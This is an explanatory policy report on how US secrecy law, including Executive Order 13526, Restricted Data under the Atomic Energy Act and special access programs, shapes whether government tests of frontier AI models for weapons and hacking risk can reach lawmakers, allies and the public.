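# Whether classified AI expertise can inform civilian regulation, public debate and international agreements

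## Background: how official secrecy works and who tests AI behind it

Governments increasingly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, in secure settings, and much of what the testers learn becomes an official secret. For example, a team of US government scientists might question a new model on a closed network and find that it gives an ordinary chemistry graduate real help toward a weapon. The team would then have to work out who else it may tell, and in how much detail.

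How much the team discloses matters as much as whom it tells. It could say only that it has tested the model, or it could add a verdict, a score, or the stage of the work at which the model helped. It could also hand over the test questions and answers. Each additional detail helps lawmakers reason about the risk but could also help someone trying to make a weapon. Specialists use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with other available tools. A lawmaker probably needs to know how large the uplift is and never needs the instructions for making a weapon, but secrecy rules sometimes make it hard to separate the two.

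### Levels, clearances and compartments

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked secret because its release could damage national security. In the United States most of the rules for it sit in a presidential order, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office, the unit of the National Archives that supervises the system, still treated the order as current in a notice of September 2026 (ISOO (2026) is the usual short name for the office and its notice). The order has three levels, which differ only in how much harm the classifying official expects from a leak:

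- Confidential means damage to national security. An AI example might be a memo recording that a model can work out, from maintenance records, which army units are short of spare radios.
- Secret means serious damage, as with a report that a model found a working attack on software the armed forces use for logistics.
- Top Secret means exceptionally grave damage, as with a transcript in which a model supplies the missing step for a biological weapon.

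These examples are invented, and a real official might well place any of them a level higher or lower. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and should choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about which one applies. A separate statute covers knowledge about nuclear weapons, which is legally called Restricted Data and is secret from the start unless the government declassifies it.

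A clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. An engineer at an AI company who has no clearance cannot read a Secret report on a model they helped build. Under the order, a cleared person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which limits them to the information their task requires. The *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026*, the Department of Defense's training course for its staff, gives the same three conditions. So a biologist with a Top Secret clearance who works on vaccine stockpiles has no right to see a model's hacking results.

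Officials may share classified information outside the executive branch, for instance with Congress, but they must ensure that it gets equivalent protection there. An emergency exception also lets an agency head authorize disclosure to people who would not otherwise qualify, in response to an imminent threat to life or in defense of the homeland. The agency must share as little information as possible with as few people as possible. It could use the exception to warn a hospital about an attack that an AI model had just made possible. The exception would be of little use to someone writing safety rules over eighteen months, and the information stays classified after the warning.

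Information within a classification level can be further divided into compartments, each open only to people on a named access list. The order's version is the "special access program". Only a few of the most senior officials may create one, either because a statute requires it or because they find that the threat to specific information is exceptional and the normal access criteria will not protect it. An agency head may limit the oversight office's access to that office's director and one other employee, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programs. If an agency put its tests of AI code-breaking into a compartment, a cleared government tester who had run a similar test elsewhere could not see the results without being on the access list.

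Below the classified levels is controlled unclassified information, which may be shared only under set conditions. The White House's *Executive Order 13556* (2010) created the program and excluded classified material and material covered by the Atomic Energy Act. A government file on an unreleased model, full of the developer's trade secrets, might carry this marking. A reader would not need a clearance, but the file could not go on a public website. Under the ISOO notice, agencies must name a date or event that ends the control, run a process for challenges to the marking, and meet set requirements when they make sharing agreements with contractors, foreign bodies and anyone else outside the executive branch. An agency that has kept a finding unclassified may therefore still have good legal grounds for not publishing it.

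### Who does the testing

The United States divides this work roughly by type of danger. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, is responsible for nuclear weapons. According to the department's *AI* page, the NNSA leads the government's evaluations of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, and the department also coordinates assessments of chemical, biological and other threats. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves.

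In April 2024, NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, by trying to make it fail or give dangerous help. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot later included the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found but said it planned to share findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations. A private company could hardly have done this testing alone, since it may not hold most of the knowledge needed to tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one.

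The Commerce Department's testing center has the broadest remit. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before release and in classified environments. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with the center in August 2024. Some of the center's work is meant to be public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a published test of chemistry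 risk that the company Scale AI produced in partnership with the center.

The center also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, through which agencies pool experts, equipment and test methods. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* dates it to November 2024 and lists its first members as the Departments of Defense (including the National Security Agency), Energy and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories joined at the outset, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce covers subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. A single finding may therefore draw on secrets from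 several agencies, and an agency can mark its contribution so that others need its consent to pass it on (originator control).

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and makes and breaks codes, tests AI models for hacking ability. Under an executive order of June 2026, its director decides which models cross a classified threshold of cyber capability. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that August, "We want access to all the models." The agency's testing methods may also stay secret. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, "at appropriate classification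 levels", with publication only where appropriate.

It is hard to tell from outside how far the NSA's role extends in practice. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the agency scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei doesn't identify the models or give the grounds. VandeHei also calls the NSA the only federal agency capable of red-teaming top models, which is hard to reconcile with the NNSA's work and the center's 40 evaluations, though the claim is more plausible for code-breaking.

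In Britain, the AI Security Institute, part of a civilian science ministry, tests whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how easily users can defeat their safeguards. It also gives the secret services access to models. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the institute to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. The institute works with the American center under a memorandum of understanding, which appears in a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026).

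### What happens in a secure test

Testers first need access to the model, which can take several forms. According to Defense One, an agency might use a model through a service that the company controls, run a copy inside a government environment, or have access for security testing of classified networks. Running a copy inside a government environment is attractive for weapons work because a tester who types a question based on secret knowledge into a company's servers reveals the secret to the company.

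NIST confirms that developers frequently give testers a different version of a model from the public one, with safeguards reduced or removed. A consumer chatbot's refusal to discuss nerve agents does not show how much information about them it could provide. Testers want to see what Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* calls the model's "unmitigated capabilities", partly because a determined user may get around the safeguards and someone who stole the model could remove them.

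The testers then run prepared sets of questions automatically, or probe the model by hand over days or months, and experts judge the answers against what they know. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff tested Claude this way for a year before work began on new defenses. The result is a judgment about one version of a model, with certain safeguards on or off, tested by people with a certain level of skill. Without those conditions, "the model can help build a weapon" could describe a product on sale to everyone or a copy without safeguards that exists only in a government laboratory. Anyone who passes on a finding therefore has to include the conditions, which may also be classified.

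AI developers are the first outsiders affected by a lack of access to classified information. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published by the industry's own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, links the sensitivity of nuclear information to uncertainty about which safeguards developers should build. A company told that its model failed can respond only if it also learns something about how the model failed.

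### What each audience needs

To write laws, legislators need to know how serious a danger is, how fast it is growing, and whether existing powers cover it. They notice when they stop getting this information. In June 2026, Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the Commerce center had been told to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

A secret briefing to a legislator does not always give the public a clear account. That same month Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The remark spread widely online, and then a journalist at The Economist posted that a US official thought Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an exercise to test the security of internal networks, as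 Defense One (2026) reported. That might make the result much less alarming, depending on what the testers gave the model to start with. Although Warner had heard the finding from the head of the agency, about as good a source as a legislator can have, the public had only his recollection and an anonymous official's correction, relayed by a journalist.

Regulators and courts need reasons they can state. An official who orders a company to hold back a model has to explain why in terms the company can contest, and a judge who upholds the order has to write an opinion. A classified finding may convince them both and still be unusable in the explanation or the opinion. In one way they need less than a legislator does, since one well-supported fact about one model may be enough to decide a case.

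Allied governments need test results they can compare. If Washington rates a model dangerous and London rates it tolerable, the two teams may disagree about the model, or they may have tested different versions with different safeguards and questions. The ratings alone don't show which. The allies need to know enough about the method to repeat the test, but the method is often what the testing agency most wants to keep secret.

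Most people will never read a technical evaluation, even a published one, so the public needs other grounds for trust, such as a known procedure or an independent body that checks the work and has a record of admitting errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) finds that the American cyber tests lack such grounds, because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside party with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. The civilian center is less of a check than it once was. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

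Treaty partners are the hardest to satisfy because they may be rivals. A government that agrees to limit its AI systems in return for limits on American ones will not take the NSA's word that the United States is complying, however detailed the summary. It needs evidence it can check with its own experts and equipment, and the United States would want the same from the other side. But neither government will want to reveal what its weapons scientists and code-breakers know.

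## Why an AI test result becomes secret and stays secret

Suppose the government scientists who found a model helping a chemistry graduate work toward a weapon have a transcript, a score and a two-page memo. Someone has to classify these records under Executive Order 13526 before they are secret, even if they are kept on a closed network.

### How the memo becomes secret

The White House order sets four conditions for original classification, the initial decision to make information secret. An official with written authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must fall into one of eight subject categories, and AI test results can easily fit several, including weapons of mass destruction, cryptology, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. The official must also be able to describe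 the damage a leak could do.

Because of the ownership condition, a result's legal status depends partly on who ran the test. If a company's staff put the same chemistry questions to their model on their own initiative, the order would not normally cover the answers. It does cover answers that federal scientists collect, even though the company owns the model. Contractors and grantees who produce something they believe needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

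Most secrets come from derivative classification, in which a person applies an earlier classification decision to a new document. Agencies write guides to what is secret in each field, and anyone who applies a guide or summarizes a classified source copies the marking, without needing their own authority to classify. A guide for AI testing might classify as Secret the stage of weapons work at which a model helps. An analyst who named that stage on a briefing slide would mark the slide Secret without having to ask whether that particular disclosure could hurt anyone.

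In 2017, the last year with available figures, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or about 840 derivative decisions for each original one, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The ratio is rough, because the agencies' data was so poor that the Information Security Oversight Office has since stopped reporting the totals. But even if it is off by a factor of ten, the person who marks an AI test result as classified is usually following guidance that someone else wrote, perhaps before the model existed.

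Copying can also prolong secrecy. An official who classifies something must set a date or event that ends the classification. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is 25. A document that draws on several sources takes the longest period among them. The chemistry memo, written in December 2026, might be declassified in 2036, but a report that combined it with a 25-year intelligence file could stay classified until about 2051. Either date is far too late to help regulate a model that its developer will probably replace within a year or two.

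Harmless facts can become secret when someone assembles them. The order allows classification by compilation if the collection reveals a connection that meets the normal standard for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. Suppose the testers wrote 300 questions, each answerable from a good chemistry textbook. No single question would be sensitive, but the whole set might show which steps government experts consider difficult, and a would-be weapon maker could use it as a study plan. A table of many models' scores could similarly show which model was most worth stealing. Outsiders will find decisions to classify a compilation hard to dispute, because each item they can see looks harmless.

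Agencies that receive a Secret memo may normally pass it on to cleared people who need it. If the memo has an originator-control marking, they must first get consent from the agency that wrote it. If the Commerce Department's testing center included one marked NSA paragraph in a ten-page report, it would have to get the NSA's consent before sending the full report to health officials, or cut the paragraph. A report with marked passages from four agencies needs consent from all four, so any one of them can stop the full report from being shared.

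The agency that classified a piece of intelligence also has the authority to declassify it (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so a report that draws on intelligence from several agencies may need a separate decision from each. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes a case in which the State Department approved a document for release, but the CIA then insisted that it stay secret.

Even a fully declassified finding may not be publishable. Testers handle unreleased models and see how developers build their safeguards. The Trade Secrets Act, a federal criminal statute, forbids government employees to reveal companies' secrets without legal authorization. So the memo could pass the national security review and still need the company's agreement or heavy editing before publication. The company may refuse, for example because a bad result would embarrass it shortly before a product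 launch.

### Limits on classification, and who can enforce them

The White House order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. If federal testers judged a model harmless and an outsider then showed that it was dangerous, the agency could not lawfully classify the original report to avoid embarrassment.

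The ban depends on motive, though, and the same report would probably also include test questions that an official could classify for a good reason. The embarrassing pages might then be withheld along with them. The order tells classifiers to move secrets into an annex, or to prepare an unclassified version, "whenever practicable", which leaves a lot to the judgment of a busy analyst.

The order also protects basic scientific research, unless the research is clearly related to national security. A study of why models answer the same question differently when someone rewords it should therefore stay unclassified. The protection does little for a test of weapons uplift, because such tests are run for national security reasons. Research on getting past a model's safeguards is a harder case, because the same paper could advance the science and show people how to misuse the model.

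Under the order, anyone who lawfully holds classified information is "encouraged and expected" to challenge its status if they think it is wrong. Agencies must protect challengers from retribution. The final appeal goes to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials whose decisions only the president can overturn. Members of the public can also bring declassification requests before it. But the panel has more than 1,200 appeals waiting, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), and over half of them are there because an agency missed a deadline. Under procedures that ISOO issued in August 2026, the panel can vote to send such cases back to the agencies, and its staff will look for decisions that could settle many appeals at once. These changes may shorten the queue, but a tester who wanted the chemistry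 verdict published could still wait through several generations of models.

Under the order, a leak does not automatically declassify information. An official could therefore be unable to discuss a test result that newspapers had already published.

### Why cleared people may never compare findings

Compartments can also keep findings from people who have clearances. For example, a biology tester might find that a model can help a little with designing a dangerous virus, and rate this a modest concern. A cyber tester at another agency might find that the same model can sometimes break into small laboratories' ordering systems, which also looks like a modest concern. Together, the findings suggest that one person could use the model to design genetic material and then get around a supplier's checks on orders for it. If each result is in its own compartment, neither tester sees the combination,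 and a policy official without access to either compartment might receive only a reassuring one-sentence summary of each result.

Nobody in this invented case has broken a rule or made an obvious mistake. The testers could ask to join each other's access lists, but they would first need a reason to think the other program held something relevant. The White House order requires agencies to keep the number of these programs to an "absolute minimum", admit a fairly small number of people to each, and review every program once a year. It doesn't require anyone to compare findings across programs. The National Security Advisor can ask agency heads for a briefing on any or all of their programs, so someone in that office could connect the findings if they thought to ask about both programs.

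Interagency groups such as the TRAINS taskforce should reduce the problem, though their members can share only what their own access permits. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often compartments have kept related AI findings apart. Compartments also protect security by preventing a spy or careless employee inside one program from exposing the others.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, governs the secrecy of nuclear findings. Section 11(y) of the 1954 act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition, which the encyclopedia entry *Born secret* quotes, excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

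The definition of Restricted Data applies no matter who produced the data or whether any official decided to protect it, so people call such information "born secret". Nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it, unlike ordinary information, which is open until someone classifies it. The government has released a lot. All information about the design and operation of commercial and research reactors is now open, according to the Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for officials who review documents. So a chatbot that explains in detail how a nuclear power station works is not revealing Restricted Data.

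The booklet also sets out how the two systems differ:

| | Ordinary classified information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive Order 13526 | Atomic Energy Act |
| Start of secrecy | An official's decision, or a copy of one | Creation of the information |
| Civilian access at the Secret level | Secret clearance | Q clearance |
| Who can declassify a document | The originating agency's reviewers | Energy Department reviewers only |
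| Automatic declassification | Yes, on a set date or event, unless exempt | No, always needs review |

The Energy Department's highest clearance is the Q. Its lower one, the L, lets the holder read ordinary Secret documents but only the Confidential level of Restricted Data. Military staff can read Restricted Data with their normal Secret or Top Secret clearances, but they need an extra approval for weapon design information. Foreign officials need a special agreement such as the one Britain has. A Commerce Department tester with an ordinary Top Secret clearance would therefore have no access to the government's answers to its own test questions on nuclear topics. The Energy Department further divides weapons information into "Sigma" categories.

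Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is still classified. Congress created the category in 1954 because the armed forces were handling more and more nuclear weapons, and soldiers changed posts too often to wait for Q clearances. It mainly covers the military use of the weapons, and the Energy and Defense Departments control it jointly. People can read it with the same clearance they would need for ordinary secrets. An AI model that worked out from old shipping records where the United States keeps its warheads might produce Formerly Restricted Data, while one that worked out how to build a warhead would produce Restricted Data.

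The Department of Energy booklet warns that raw intelligence about a foreign country's nuclear program can move out of the Restricted Data category, but an American expert's analysis of it might fall back in because it might reveal American technology. The analysis need not be detailed: "A simple statement on the viability of the design would be enough." Although the booklet is discussing foreign governments, the same reasoning seems to apply to a design sketched by an AI model. If a weapons scientist read the sketch and told the developer "this would work", even that short remark might be Restricted Data, and so as secret as the transcript. One way to avoid this is to describe warning signs in users' questions without grading any answers, as the NNSA did for Anthropic.

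The Energy Department has long claimed that the category also covers private inventions. Secrecy News, the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, first reported that SILEX, a process that enriches uranium with lasers, was the only case of the government classifying privately generated information under the act. It corrected this after the department's director of classification recalled another laser process and a former director recalled some laser fusion technology that the company KMS Fusion had developed in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the department's predecessor, had published a notice telling "any person" working on isotope separation to report any process they had shown to work, so that the commission could advise them on classification. These cases show how officials read the act, but not that a court would agree.

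### United States v. Progressive

According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, only one court has directly considered the born-secret rule. In 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and pieced together what he learned. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the attorney general seek a court order against anyone who "is about to" violate it.

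The government's argument was close to classification by compilation. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, the government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publication, though with some apprehension.

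American courts very rarely order someone not to publish. Such an order is a prior restraint, and judges presume that it is unconstitutional. Under the test that Mark and Scher take from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Judge Warren thought that an article on the hydrogen bomb met this test, and he blocked its publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter containing much the same information. No higher court reviewed his decision, and it does not bind other judges.

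It would leave a large gap even if it did. As Secrecy News points out, the government had already generated and classified the information in Morland's article, so Warren did not have to decide whether the act covers an idea that no government scientist has had. A very capable model might produce such an idea.

There has been little litigation since, which is the main reason the born-secret rule has survived for decades. One reason is that a trial could reveal more than the original leak. Prosecutors may have to show classified evidence to prove their case, so agencies often prefer to deal with leaks internally. When the government prosecutes, it tends to use other laws. Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008 on charges of spying for Israel, had shared documents that included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but Mark and Scher note that the charge was espionage.

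### Can a model's answer be Restricted Data?

Under the wording of the Atomic Energy Act, an AI model's answer about nuclear weapon design is probably Restricted Data, even if every source in the model's training data was public. The definition covers "all data" on weapon design and has no exception for text that a machine assembled. Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" that the law would treat such an answer as a communication of Restricted Data. They compare it to the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public information. They say the government classified his design and made it illegal to distribute.

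"High chance" seems a little strong, given that it relies on one unreviewed injunction. A model that repeats a declassified fact is not producing Restricted Data, because the act excludes such facts. The case is harder when the model combines several such facts or fills in a step that no public source contains.

Export controls raise a similar problem, although the rules themselves are public. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about military equipment, and each model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. Nobody built the equipment to check the answers. Export controls exempt information that is already public, but the article gives three reasons why the exemption may not cover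 a model's output. The model may combine scattered facts into something unpublished, its sources may not meet the legal definition of public, and a reply to one user is not a publication. Classifying a single item may take an expert hours, while a chatbot has to answer in seconds and can't reliably identify the user.

It also matters whether the public can download the model. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and can filter the replies, Zhang and Henderson suggest that only the dangerous replies would be born secret. If the company releases the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and users can extract nuclear secrets from them, the weights themselves might be born secret. Thousands of people could then have Restricted Data on their home computers, and the government would have no practical way to get it back. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects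 what people write with a model but not the model's weights, which would give the government a stronger legal case for restricting a release than for restricting a chat.

### May a company check its own model?

A developer can probably ask its model for nuclear secrets, as a test, without committing a crime. Zhang and Henderson describe the criminal provisions as applying to people who communicate, receive or tamper with Restricted Data while intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. A safety tester has no such intention, but the "reason to believe" standard is a greater legal risk because Judge Warren seemed to infer it from how dangerous the article was. A company that has publicly warned about nuclear misuse, and then sends a worrying transcript to an outside contractor, could have to explain why it had no reason to believe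 the transcript would be used to injure the United States.

An AI company can get its model to answer a question about nuclear weapons more easily than it can judge the answer, because staff without clearances cannot tell whether a step missing from the textbooks is right. An official with a Q clearance may know but may not be allowed to tell them. The company could therefore have a nuclear secret in its logs without knowing it, or spend months building safeguards against a design that would never have worked.

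One solution is for the government to do the testing, as the NNSA did with Claude. Another is to let company staff work inside the classified system. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a cloud computing environment for Secret Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services. A developer's cleared employees could in principle grade answers there, but they could not share the grades with the uncleared colleagues who train the model.

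Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and a clear procedure, because private conversations with officials may work for a handful of large companies but not for the smaller ones that follow. Two members of Congress have proposed part of this in a House bill, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (ATOMIC Act, 2026), which would have the Energy Department's laboratories test advanced models for nuclear risks. The bill lists the "generation of restricted data" among the events that count as an "AI nuclear incident", and it would apply to developers that have invested $2 billion in AI over five years or used an enormous amount of computing power, as KSL NewsRadio's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports. It would make it clearer who does the testing, but a developer could still find it difficult to learn which of its model's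 outputs were accurate enough to cause concern.

### Are the rules too strict?

The best historical argument for strict secrecy predates the Atomic Energy Act. Around 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others voluntarily held back several papers. Probably the most important one reported a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, of which they never obtained enough. Mark and Scher cite this history in describing how the government might classify AI research itself. Lacking one correct number, which a layperson would see no obvious military use for, may have delayed the German program by years. Officials who refuse to release one small fact about a model's answer can reasonably say that they don't know which fact an enemy is missing.

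A release of weights strengthens the argument, since nobody can undo it. Mark and Scher also note that only nine states are known to have nuclear weapons, and that there are no widely publicized reports of any other group having one. They concede that secrecy may have contributed indirectly, and this record is weak evidence. The Department of Energy booklet explains that the fuel for a nuclear weapon is costly and difficult to produce, so the shortage of plutonium and enriched uranium could be the main reason so few have these weapons. But the department keeps production methods secret to maintain that shortage.

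Critics can point to Phillips and Morland, who worked out much of how nuclear weapons are designed without secret documents. Phillips wanted to show that almost any intelligent person could design a bomb, so the government should guard plutonium more carefully. Zhang and Henderson similarly suggest that if ordinary people can use AI models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps worry less about the information and more about what people do with it. This argument is persuasive for a determined physicist who already has most of the information, but less so for someone who would never have found it without the model.

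Much of the disagreement depends on how specific a disclosure is. The case for secrecy is strong when a statement would confirm that the device in a particular sketch would explode. Lawmakers mostly need more general findings, such as that a model gave a graduate substantial help over several hundred questions. Such a finding confirms no single answer, although a thief might learn from it which model to steal. The born-secret rule gives officials good reason to be nervous about disclosing even that, but the rule covers only nuclear matters. For chemistry, biology and hacking, officials use their judgment to classify information under an executive order, and the agency that made the decision can usually change it.

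## How US results on frontier models left public view in 2026

In 2026, President Trump ordered a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, and officials reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing center to stop publishing its own reports on models. The second step would keep results from the public without classifying them. How much the public lost depends on the center's earlier reports, which were useful but mostly covered American models in passing.

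### What the center published before June

Only a handful of the center's more than 40 evaluations have become public reports. In late 2024 its predecessor and the British institute published a joint test of a model, run before the model's release. NIST lists this test among the center's work. The model reports that followed were about Chinese models. The first, in autumn 2025, covered several models from DeepSeek. In December CAISI (2025) reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, including how often it repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points.

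Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick welcomed the first DeepSeek report in NIST's announcement, saying it "is clear that American AI dominates." Any administration would have more reason to publish a result like that than a finding that an American product can help someone attack a power grid.

CAISI's May 1, 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good example of what outsiders could learn. V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. CAISI ran it and several American models on nine benchmarks (standard tests) in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI had committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

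DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind American models, but the center put the gap at about eight months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro got 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. The gap may be smaller on GPQA-Diamond because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, or because models have little room left to differ on a test where they all score about 90%.

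To combine the results, the center borrowed a method from the marking of exams, called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model therefore solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The center found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving the five fields equal weight. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, each plus or minus 28. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

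The center also gave the computing budget for each test and the settings it used, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to rule out a mistake in its setup. Another laboratory could repeat most of this work. Because the center needed American models for comparison, it also published official scores for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

The center's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Four days after the DeepSeek report, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. NIST said the agreements were meant to support information sharing, voluntary product improvements, and the government's understanding of AI capabilities and international competition.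 They allowed tests in classified environments, and the center did not commit in its announcement to publishing any results.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Section 3, on testing frontier models, gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security secretaries 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber capabilities. The secretaries also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Defense Secretary acts through the director of the NSA, and the Homeland Security Secretary through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

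The NSA's director makes the determination. The wording leaves unclear whether this means setting the threshold or deciding which models cross it, but commentators generally assume that the director does at least the second. The director must consult the head of CISA and two White House officials, but not NIST, the parent agency of the civilian testing center. NIST has a consulting role in designing the process but no guaranteed say about any particular model.

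Under the order, officials share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn its own model's result. The order does not list Congress, state regulators, allied governments or the public as recipients. It neither requires nor prohibits an unclassified summary. The agencies could publish the names of covered models if they decided the names were not secret.

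The access program is the part that developers can refuse. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development would be covered. It may also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners, which might include banks or power companies. In the order's text, the 30 days lead up to the release to trusted partners, which could come before the public release that some news reports described as the end of the period. Section 3 states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

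Developers can't opt out of the assessment itself. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label has little direct legal effect, since a covered model needs no license, but it could worry customers or investors. The order also gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. Separately from the order, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

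An earlier draft set the review period at 90 days. Trump rejected that version hours before a planned signing in May, and White House adviser David Sacks said the shorter, 30-day period would let companies take part without delaying releases. Thirty days is short compared with the year the NNSA spent testing Claude, though many hacking tests run automatically and should go faster. The Congressional Research Service's list of possible gaps in the program includes insufficient review, major developers declining to join, and criteria that cover too few models.

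Section 3 also covers only hacking. The order sets up no equivalent process for biological, chemical or nuclear risks, and it does not direct the Commerce center to stop publishing.

### The reported halt

That instruction came separately, according to a Wall Street Journal report of June 9 that relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. The center would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Some officials reportedly objected that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger center the week before.

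The White House did not publicly explain the pause. A spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Senator Budd's letter followed later in June. According to ABC News, Congress was asking by August why the reports had stopped.

The center still published some results, including a 21-page report on July 17 on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. Britain's institute, UK AISI, which has continued to name American models in its public findings, reported in July that the two models also performed about equally on its own short hacking tests.

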